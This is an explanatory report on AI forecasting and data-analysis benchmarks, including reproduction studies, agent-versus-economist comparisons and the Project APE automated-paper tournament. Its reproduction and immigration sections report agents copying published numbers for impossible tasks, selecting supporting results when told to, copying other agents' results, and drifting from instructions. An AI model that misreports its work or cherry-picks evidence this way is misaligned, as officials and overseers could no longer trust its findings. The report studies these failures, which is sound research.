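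In spring, the confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have been nearly 5 points better or the bots more than 2 points better. The summer score is closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence of a tie because its p-value implies a wider margin of error, roughly 6 points either way. To show that the two teams were practically equal, Metaculus would have to choose a gap too small to matter, perhaps 2 points, and ask enough questions to bring the whole interval within that distance of zero. Both results still rule out a gap as large as the 20 points of Q2 2025.

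The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer, four Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Combining bots' forecasts helps a lot, as it does with people's. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undoes the benefit, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. A government would probably need several good systems, and a way to identify them, to get forecasts as good as the Pro team's.

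Bots and people also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. A bot made by the company Preseen came third in the spring contest. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. But he compares these results to exhibition matches. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who finishes first.

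AI forecasters may not get much better than they are now. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses a prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. The results so far are compatible with that view. Even so, human-level forecasts would be far more useful if they were cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that an AI system finished in five minutes after consulting 212 sources. A team of superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

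### General models and forecasting scaffolds

The best bots are specialised products, and a system trained for code and AI research might not forecast as well. But most of the specialisation is in the scaffold around the model, and the model itself is usually an ordinary commercial one, such as GPT or Claude. Some companies also train their own models. For example, Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary results on dataset questions, combines its own models with commercial ones.

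Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Metaculus tests many general models by giving each the same short prompt and a summary of the news, then combining five of its forecasts. The best of these simple bots came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, but the best one this spring, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173, so better scaffolds now make more of a difference. An elaborate scaffold isn't always necessary, however. In the January ForecastBench results, Cassi's pipeline only tied with xAI's entry, which averaged eight forecasts from an early version of Grok 4.20 with web search and a programming tool.

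Extended reasoning seems to improve models' forecasts. Wilson reports eight spring comparisons in which Metaculus ran the same model with more and less reasoning, and the version that reasoned more did better every time. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Companies develop this reasoning largely by training models on maths and code, so the results are some evidence that the skill carries over to forecasting.

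But improvements in coding haven't led to equally large improvements in forecasting. With Metaculus's standard prompt, o3 scored 8.5 and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 8.6, although GPT-5.2 came out months later and was a much better programmer. Each score has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so GPT-5.2 could still be a modestly better forecaster. In a survey of bot makers, using GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's performance, while using one of Anthropic's Opus models, which are strong at coding, had a correlation of about zero. Neither correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

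Skill at working as an agent probably matters more for forecasting than skill at programming. De Neufville used to think forecasting depended heavily on a feel for how things tend to go, which models lack. He now thinks people often use judgment in place of research they don't have time to do. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A coding agent can already find files, extract data and run calculations. It could probably build a decent forecasting scaffold too, since hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament.

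Some of the remaining errors are technical, such as failing to load web pages. Others are errors of judgment. De Neufville finds that the agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would notice.

### What happens if a law passes

Tournament questions are mostly short-range and precisely worded. FutureEval's spring questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The decision-makers who consult Good Judgment tend to ask about new political situations and emerging risks, where data are scarce.

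Policy questions are also often conditional. An official deciding whether to support a bill needs to know what will happen if it passes and if it doesn't. Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition.

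Those models are now old, and the only available account of the test is second-hand. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that they expect the ability to improve gradually. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. The researchers are working on a new benchmark that should measure this.

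An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead an official, because the conditions that lead to a law may also affect the outcome. Suppose the economy next year is equally likely to be strong or weak, and parliament is more likely to raise the minimum wage if it is strong:

| Economy | Chance that the rise passes | Chance that unemployment goes up without it | Chance that unemployment goes up with it |
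| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| Weak | 20% | 60% | 65% |

The higher minimum wage adds 5 percentage points to the chance that unemployment goes up, from 10% to 15% in a strong economy and from 60% to 65% in a weak one. If the increase passes, there is an 80% chance that the economy is strong, so the correct conditional forecast is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 65% = 25%. If it fails, there is an 80% chance that the economy is weak, so the forecast is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%. An official who simply compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that raising the minimum wage halves the chance that unemployment goes up.

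The remedy is to compare forecasts that assume the same economic conditions, 15% with 10% and 65% with 60%. Real laws involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that nobody would ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI system could produce them at little extra cost. At least one company does something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

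Vivalt could check causal forecasts against randomised trials, but parliaments don't pass laws at random, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference the change makes. This should show whether an AI system that is good at ordinary forecasts is also good at causal ones. Real economies are harder to predict than a game, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal forecasts could be similar in both.

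### Distant and vague questions

Many policy goals are too vague to forecast until someone has defined them. To get a forecast of whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed, Astral Codex Ten had to ask whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. That question still doesn't specify whether to count colds or the people who catch them. One of the AI systems flagged that it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved, because the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people have colds. Even professional question writers often miss such problems. Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament.

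The two AI systems that Astral Codex Ten consulted put the chance of halving colds at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since all three may have relied on the same published sources and assumptions about how slowly medicine advances.

Tournaments provide little evidence of accuracy at that range. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, so early scores come from questions that resolve quickly. Of the market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, more than a third were still open two years later. Astral Codex Ten also asked the two AI systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author continued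 to support such a treaty despite these forecasts, arguing that AI forecasters have no track record with events this unusual.

Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record so far. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it did so within months. Errors that are nearly always in the same direction are unlikely to be bad luck, though events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and some experts don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI. A government that used such forecasts to decide when it would need new AI rules would probably have them ready too late.

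For many decisions, a more accurate probability wouldn't be enough. De Neufville argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely, which means going through many alternatives. A panel of human forecasters is usually too slow and expensive for that. An official could ask an AI system about fifty variants of a bill in an afternoon, but the answers would be conditional forecasts, which the tournaments have barely tested.

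## Analysing social data: reproduction tests and comparisons with human analysts

Coding skill should help most with analysing existing data, because most of that work is programming. The rest takes judgment, since a policy question rarely comes with instructions on which records to use or how to measure the outcome.

In the simplest tests, an AI tries to obtain already published results. Reproduction means getting a study's results again from its original data, while replication means testing its claim with new data. If a study of one region's payroll records found that a higher minimum wage did not reduce employment, rerunning the analysis on those records would be a reproduction, and checking another region's records would be a replication. A successful reproduction can still repeat a mistake in the original code.

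### Rerunning the original code

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents both the data and the original code. They searched for papers on 13 subjects, including inequality, polarisation and misinformation, mostly in leading general science journals. They kept 54 whose code still worked and wrote 221 tasks, such as finding a particular regression coefficient. They removed titles and authors' names and blocked web search so that the agents couldn't look up the answers.

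Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. These rates are lower because each paper has about four tasks, all of which must be right.

Much of the gap between the two agents came from how well they fixed ordinary software problems. Published code often refers to a folder on the author's computer or needs an unlisted package. Claude Code fixed such problems every time, whereas Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. When Codex did answer, it was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Better coding agents should therefore be better at reproduction, and progress has been fast. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an older reproduction benchmark that covers several sciences.

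Claude Code probably didn't get its score by remembering the papers. It could fully identify only 11.1% of them from their anonymous files, and it did slightly better on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%). But hiding titles and authors does seem to lower scores. On CORE-Bench's social science papers, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see this information, but without it Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%.

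Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. Over three runs, each agent did so in all of its 30 attempts. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, Claude Code gave a number in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3, apparently by copying the result from the paper. An agent that does this is useless as an auditor because it confirms findings it could not check. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but an easy precaution is to keep the published results from the agent and compare the numbers afterwards.

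### Writing the code from the paper's description

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by withholding the code. They used 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. A language model extracted each paper's description of its methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the data, and had to write code to fill in the tables.

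The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. The best system's estimates fell inside the original 95% confidence interval for over 80% of its coefficients. At best, only about a quarter of the tables earned the top grade, which for a single number means being within 2% of the original.

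These figures leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best system produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to estimate, so it got the right sign for only about 78% of the total.

GPT-5.4 had both the highest and the lowest rate of sign agreement. It reached 91% in the OpenCode scaffold, where it made more than twice as many tool calls as other systems, and 75% in a simpler scaffold.

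Many of the errors originated in the papers. One paper used data that recorded political parties as numbers, but it didn't explain which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly guessed 200. A human researcher could ask the authors.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found similar gaps in a well-known study of immigration and support for the welfare state. Working from the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and statistical significance of 68.6% of the study's 72 coefficients and Codex matched 77.8%, but they almost never reproduced the exact values. With the original code, both matched everything except one apparent misprint in the published table. One detail missing from the immigration paper was how to treat a household income of 999,996, the value used for people who had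 not answered. An analyst who took it literally would count those people among the richest in the survey.

Repeated runs also give different results. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 papers three times each. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs of the same agent, the two estimates of a coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single attempt that fails to match a published number is therefore weak evidence against the paper. If several attempts agree with each other and contradict the paper, a person would have good reason to examine it.

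### Finding new data for a replication

Replication also requires finding suitable data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this using 39 published claims that human teams had already checked on new data, of which 20 had held up and 19 had not. It divides the work into 3,128 checkpoints, such as identifying the original sample, locating new data, planning the analysis and running it, so an agent can earn credit for the parts it does well.

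These are the results for GPT-5, the model whose final conclusions were most accurate:

| Part of the work | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Extracting the key facts from the original paper | 64 out of 100 (human annotators: 71) |
| Finding at least one of the required data sources | 63% of studies |
| Finding all the required data sources | 16% of studies |
| Setting up and running the analysis | 95 out of 100 |
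| Agreeing with the human team on whether the claim held up | 77% of claims |

GPT-5 was good at programming but poor at finding data. The search test covered 19 studies whose new data were on the web, and GPT-5 found everything it needed for only three. The scoring recognised only the sources that the human team had used, so an agent that found a different but equally suitable survey would have got no credit.

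Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the correct data for the later stages, whatever their searches had found, so the 77% in the last row is not a success rate for complete replications. An agent that had to rely on its own search would presumably do worse. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, agreed with the human teams on 49% of the claims, which is no better than chance.

Getting an analysis to run without errors turned out to be a different ability from reaching the right conclusion. When agents translated the original code into Python, the programming language they handle best, more of the analyses ran, but the translation sometimes changed the numbers. When GPT-5 had to write all the code itself, it explored the data more carefully first and so made better plans, but its conclusions agreed less often with those of the human teams.

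All four models in this test are now old, and their weakness in searching may be shrinking. De Neufville's example of a forecasting agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic suggests that newer systems can find obscure records when it is clear which record is needed. It is harder to recognise which of several plausible datasets measures the right thing.

### Extending a published study

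Governments often want to know whether an old finding still holds. Checking this falls between reproduction and new research, because the method exists but someone has to collect recent data and make them compatible with the old records.

In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall released a paper created entirely by Claude Code that extended one of his earlier studies of voting by mail. Graham Straus, working independently of Hall, then checked it against work done by hand. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend a Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) concludes that Claude Code did "a remarkably good job" in under an hour with very little oversight. It made some small mistakes, which Straus and Hall think a human would also have been likely to make.

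Hall said in the Niskanen Center interview *Can AI Vibe Research Replace Social Science* that the new data did not change the old estimates much. The estimated effect on the Democrats' vote share, which had been close to zero, became slightly smaller and more precise.

The audit is useful because a person traced the work in detail, which is rare in evaluations. But it covers one paper, and the original authors had already made the hardest decisions, including which comparisons to make. It was also a forgiving test, because an agent that leans towards the published result will look accurate when the correct answer is that little has changed.

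### The same question for economists and AI systems

Serafin Grundl, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tested agents on a question with no published answer to match. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), Grundl gave three AI systems and 146 human research teams the same data on DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived illegally as children live and work in the country. They had to estimate how much eligibility changed people's chances of working full-time.

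The task had three versions. One left the study design almost entirely open, one prescribed the design but left many smaller choices to the analyst, and one supplied a clean dataset and a tightly specified method.

The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* reports that the AI systems and the humans had similar median estimates. Repeated runs of the same AI system gave widely varying answers, sometimes with opposite signs, but the human estimates had wider tails, meaning that more of them were extremely high or low.

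Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work, so the narrower range doesn't show that the AI systems were more accurate. A hundred copies of one model can agree closely because they share a questionable assumption. The similar medians are more reassuring, since economists and AI systems probably make at least some different mistakes, although the models learned their methods from economists' writing. An official who can commission only one analysis still benefits from thinner tails, because they reduce the risk of getting an extreme estimate.

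### What an AI reviewer can establish

Grundl then had three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rank the submissions. Each model read the code and reports for the same 300 groups of four submissions, one from a human team and one from each of the three AI systems. In each model's average rankings, Codex with GPT-5.4 came first, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third, and the humans last.

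Reviewers favouring their own systems can't explain this order, because Opus 4.6 ranked its own system's work below both of OpenAI's entries and Gemini had no entry in the contest. The reviewers might still all be biased towards the way AI systems write, with tidy code, long lists of extra checks and every choice explained. An economist may have run the same checks without describing them.

An LLM judge is more useful for finding specific faults that a person can verify, such as a program that drops people under 18 when, according to the report, they are included. Kohler and colleagues used a model in this way to find where an agent's code departed from the original, then had people audit a sample. The auditors confirmed that 49 of 53 flagged differences were meaningful. The model was less reliable at explaining where the errors came from. The auditors confirmed its explanation for only 33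 of the 49 and were unsure about another 10.

Ranking submissions overall requires a harder judgment about whether a comparison between two groups of immigrants isolates the effect of the programme. Grundl found that AI reviewers judged the AI submissions to be better. To test whether their rankings reflect quality, researchers could plant known errors in some submissions and see whether those submissions fall in the ranking, or ask economists to rank the same groups of submissions without telling them who wrote each one.

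### How small choices change the answer

Cummins found that the settings of a simulated survey can reverse its result. Agents have just as many choices that can affect the result when they analyse real data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed. An earlier study had put similar questions to 164 teams of human researchers, which took about 27 years of work. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

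The middle half of the agents' estimates of growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points per year. Nearly all of this spread came from whether an agent measured volume in shares or dollars. If the price of a share rises from $200 to $400 while daily trading falls from 100 million shares to 80 million, volume falls by 20% in shares but rises by 60% in dollars, from $20 billion to $32 billion. Among agents that used the same measure, the spread was about a quarter of a percentage point or less.

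Both choices are defensible, and a reader who sees only one report wouldn't know that the other choice would have changed the answer. Policy analysis has many choices like this. For example, a higher minimum wage could reduce the number of hours worked without changing the number of jobs, so an analyst's conclusion could depend on which of the two they measure.

The agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams had, and the two Anthropic models in the experiment, Opus and Sonnet, each tended to use particular measures. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the disagreement among the agents' estimates. Those estimates moved much closer together after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, mostly because the agents copied the methods in them. In trial runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some agents found and copied others' results.

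Gao and Xiao then used agents to expose such choices. For each of ten published studies, mostly about information systems and finance, one agent listed the defensible ways to do the analysis and another threw out those it judged invalid. A third ran every remaining combination, and a fourth checked the code. The agents produced 1,755 estimates across the ten studies, at a cost of tens of dollars per study.

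The valid analyses usually agreed with the direction of the published effects, but often didn't find them statistically significant. Only two of the ten studies had a main finding that stayed significant in most of the valid analyses. In one study, 95% of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also statistically significant. This depended mainly on how the uncertainty was calculated. If a law applies to whole cities, treating a thousand residents of one city as a thousand independent tests of the law makes the result look far too certain.

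Five of the studies included explicit claims that their results were robust to other choices, but the agents found that the studies' own data did not support those claims. Such checks could be valuable to a ministry about to base a policy on one paper. But the findings depend heavily on which analyses count as valid, and an agent decided that using fixed criteria. In three studies, it rejected the original authors' main choice. Econometricians would have to review those rejections before anyone concluded that the authors were wrong.

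### Similar estimates, opposite conclusions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues separately tested how AI agents interpret their regression results. They used a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Claude Code, now running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data 20 times. Each run planned a study, wrote the code and reached a conclusion.

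With neutral instructions, the agents mostly agreed with the human teams. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, compared with 359 from Codex and 342 from a sample of 20 human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were too close to zero to show an effect. Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs, Codex in 3 of 20, and the human teams in 8 of 72.

The researchers then changed the instructions in two ways. One version told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The other told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded that the hypothesis was right:

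| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Agent is told what it believes | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Agent is told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Telling the agents what they believed hardly changed their average estimates, and the small increases in support could be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had found slightly more negative effects than neutral teams, so the agents may be less biased than people in this respect.

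The instruction to select supporting results reversed Claude Code's conclusions while barely changing its estimates. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the full set of estimates would have concluded that the instruction had no effect. But a typical run produced about fifty estimates, so even under neutral instructions Claude Code had roughly ten significant negative ones to choose from.

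Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A good plan includes a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support for the hypothesis, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six policies. Under the slanted instructions, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis.

That explanation seems incomplete. Nine plans also lacked a rule under neutral instructions, and only two of those runs found support. Under the slanted instructions, 18 runs found support, so they must have included at least six of the eight runs with a rule. A rule that the agent writes and applies itself is therefore weak protection. It would be safer for someone else to set the rule before the analysis and apply it to the complete table of estimates, which takes a few minutes.

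Claude Code may simply have been following a blatant instruction, but an adviser who asks for "the strongest defensible evidence" for a minister's policy is asking for nearly the same thing. The human teams received no similar instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people would resist it better. The teams' written conclusions also depended only partly on their estimates, since the proportion of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

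Codex is not necessarily the safer choice, either. In the test with ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents a similar instruction to favour results that matched the published paper. Codex correctly reported that the task was impossible in 27 of 30 attempts when it had the paper, but in only 18 when it also had the instruction. Claude Code did so in 19 attempts with the paper alone and 21 with the instruction added. The test used earlier versions of both systems and a different task, so a ministry would have to test its chosen system on the kind of work it plans to assign.

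### Checking an automated search on later data

Undisclosed search is another risk when agents analyse data. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) tested a way to allow the search but check its results fairly.

Shin had Claude Code search for a way to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. Claude Code could edit only the file that contained the method for combining the forecasts, and a separate program measured each method's error on forecasts from 2000 to 2016. A log recorded all 661 attempts from three independent searches, including the failures.

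After the searches ended, Shin collected data for 2017 to 2025 and tested each search's best method on them once. Data set aside for this purpose are called a holdout. The table compares each method's typical error (root-mean-square error) with that of the simple average:

| Method | 2000–2016, used in the search | 2017–2025, holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 14% lower |
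| Search 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| Search 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher |

All three methods looked like clear improvements on the data used in the search. On the later data, one was worse than the simple average and the most impressive one lost more than half its advantage. Without the holdout, someone choosing between the results of searches 1 and 3 would have picked the one that failed.

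The two successful methods also beat the original study's best methods on the later data, so the agent may have found something useful. But the holdout has only 36 quarters, and neither improvement over the simple average is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.13). Shin also warns that the results may be contaminated, since the model may have known about events such as the 2020 recession from its training text.

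According to the log, the agent drifted from its instructions. Shin had asked for a better way to tune one method and told the agent not to combine it with others, although the instructions also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. As improvements became harder to find, the searches moved towards other methods. Search 2, which did best on the later data, largely replaced the original approach with a ranking of forecasters, while search 3 stayed closest to the assignment and failed the holdout test. The drift was useful here, but a researcher who wanted to know whether the original method could work would have got an answer to a different question.

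Shin's check works because researchers eventually learn how fast the economy grew. They can't learn the effect of a minimum wage in the same way from later payroll records. A holdout can detect when an agent has fitted its model to quirks in the old records, but it can't detect a wrong choice of comparison region, because the same bad comparison may give the same wrong answer in the new data.

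## Policy papers written from start to finish by AI

People chose the questions for the agents in the reproduction tests and in Grundl's study of DACA. An automated policy researcher would also have to find questions worth asking. The largest test of this is Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Nobody rigorously evaluates most of the world's policies, and the lab wants to know whether AI could do it automatically.

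### How APE produces a paper

In Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 does most of the work, according to a summary of the project. It proposes a question, downloads public data, writes programs to estimate a policy's effect and drafts the paper. If the data are unavailable, it has to switch to another question instead of making numbers up. Eleven other models from seven companies help rank ideas, audit code and review drafts.

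The review process imitates an academic journal's. Several models check the draft independently as advisers, and others look at the theory, the tables and charts, and the prose. Simulated referees then write reports, and Claude Code revises the paper. Separate checks scan the code for fabricated data and test whether it produces the same results when run again. A paper that fails gets "virtual losses", which lower its ranking as if it had lost to real opponents.

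People play some part at the start. Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) found a settings file in each paper's folder, where a user chooses the policy area, the statistical method, whether to use modern or historical data, and how adventurous the agent should be. Yanagizawa-Drott said in February that each paper needed at least some initial human input.

Most of the papers use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one region raises its minimum wage and restaurant jobs there grow from 100,000 to 104,000, while restaurant jobs in a neighbouring region that doesn't raise its minimum wage grow from 100,000 to 106,000. The estimated effect of the increase is 4,000 − 6,000, or a loss of 2,000 jobs. The arithmetic is easy, but the estimate is right only if jobs in both regions would have grown equally without the wage increase. An analyst has to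 judge whether that is plausible.

### The tournament and its standings

Every finished paper enters a tournament against other APE papers and recent articles from two leading journals, the American Economic Review and the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers without being told who wrote them and picks the better one. It is instructed to favour original questions, credible methods and honesty about limitations, even if the paper finds no effect. The lab chose a judge from a different company than Claude's because models may favour their own writing. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so a habit of picking the first paper can't decide the result.

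The results feed into TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed. It gives each paper an estimated quality and an uncertainty, which shrinks with more matches. The ranking uses the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, which stops a paper from reaching the top by winning two matches through luck. A paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 24, while a newer paper with the same estimate and an uncertainty of 5 scores 15.

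AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human ones in mid-February 2026. By early March, they were winning between 4.7% and 7.6%, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a set of summaries of a newsletter by the economist Scott Cunningham. In April, human papers were winning 82.9%, leaving about 17% for the AI papers. Some of this apparently rapid progress may come from a change of judge rather than from the papers, because the lab had used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, in February.

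The standings on 13 April come from Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, who collected the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, the human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. By the usual Elo formula, a paper with a 480-point lead should win about 94% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−480/400)) ≈ 0.94

The actual figure, 83%, is lower, perhaps because papers of each kind vary a lot and the matches don't pair them at random. The judge still clearly preferred the human papers. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better.

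### Weak ideas or weak execution

An AI paper could lose because its question is dull or its analysis is poor. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to separate these two causes using 912 APE papers and 41 of the human papers.

To score the idea alone, Li had a language model condense each abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words. The paragraph covered the problem, the gap in existing research, the question, the method and the claimed contribution, but left out the results. Two smaller models then rated it on four tiers from "limited" to "exceptional". Their developers had trained them on thousands of publication decisions to predict how prestigious a journal an idea could reach. Li's measure is the average probability the two models gave to "exceptional".

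For execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full paper and scored it from 1 to 5 on six criteria, which Li combined into a weighted average. These are the main results:

| Measure | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Idea** (probability of "exceptional") | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| **Execution** (weighted average) | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why the effect occurs and where else it would hold | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
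| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Strategy for isolating the effect | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 |
| Checks that the result survives other choices | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

The AI papers match the human ones on robustness checks, which mostly involve running many variations of a program. They are furthest behind on explaining why a policy works, which an official needs to know before copying it elsewhere. Their data is also lower in quality, perhaps partly because APE uses only public data that a program can download, whereas economists can collect their own or negotiate for confidential tax records.

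Li attributes 71% of the total quality gap to ideas and 29% to execution. These percentages are each gap's share of the sum of the two standardised gaps (for ideas, 2.23 ÷ (2.23 + 0.90) = 71%). This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the two gaps come from different models using different scales. A noisier measure of execution would make the execution gap look smaller even if the papers were the same.

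Across all the papers in the tournament, rank correlated more strongly with execution score (0.40) than with idea score (0.22). Li attributes this to the judge's access to the data, tables and prose as well as the question. The execution scores also come from the same model as the tournament verdicts, which probably raises their correlation with rank. Even so, the 71% can't be read as the share of defeats that better ideas would have prevented.

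The idea score's tier labels are too generous to take literally. The top tier is meant for papers that meet the standard of the American Economic Review and a few similar journals, while the American Economic Journal series belongs in the second tier. Only nine of the 41 human papers came from the Review, but the better calibrated of the two models put 30 of them in the top tier. It also put 23% of the AI papers there, or about 209. Both models learned mainly from research on management rather than economics. Their labels may still reflect a real difference between the human and AI papers.

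Li also found that seven AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. For comparison, about a quarter of the human papers would do so if their idea and execution scores are almost unrelated, as the scores are in general. On both measures, 76 AI papers (8.3%) beat the bottom quarter of human papers.

Studies in which people judged the ideas have more mixed results, although they concern AI research rather than policy. Li cites an experiment in which specialists rated a language model's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* describes a follow-up in which 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a model. Once people saw the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas, which removed the model's earlier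 advantage. This test is much better controlled than Li's, because random assignment meant that the same kind of people carried out both sets of ideas. It suggests that a 150-word summary is a poor basis for judging an idea.

Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in AI research, where an agent handled the engineering but chose and tested its hypotheses badly. Together, these results make it likely that APE is weak at choosing questions, though nobody has a good estimate of how much of the gap this explains.

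### Reliance on one method

Difference-in-differences was the main method in 74% of the AI papers Li examined, compared with 24% of the human ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, found a similar preference in an earlier set of 592 APE papers, 64% of which stated that they used it or a closely related method. About 35% of the papers in his comparison group mentioned the method, but that group was broader than Li's and consisted of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers in applied microeconomics.

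The APE pipeline looks for sudden policy changes, which suit this method, and users can also request a method in the settings file. The share therefore doesn't reflect only what Claude would choose. But Goldsmith-Pinkham's concern applies whoever chose the method. It is the easiest method for a program to apply mechanically, but using it well takes a lot of care and discretion.

The preference also limits which policies the system can study. A reform that starts everywhere in a country on the same day leaves no unaffected region for comparison. Some of the most important policies start this way, including most national taxes and many rules on AI. Li suggests that the narrow range of methods may be one reason the ideas score badly, since researchers who know one method tend to ask only the questions they can answer with it.

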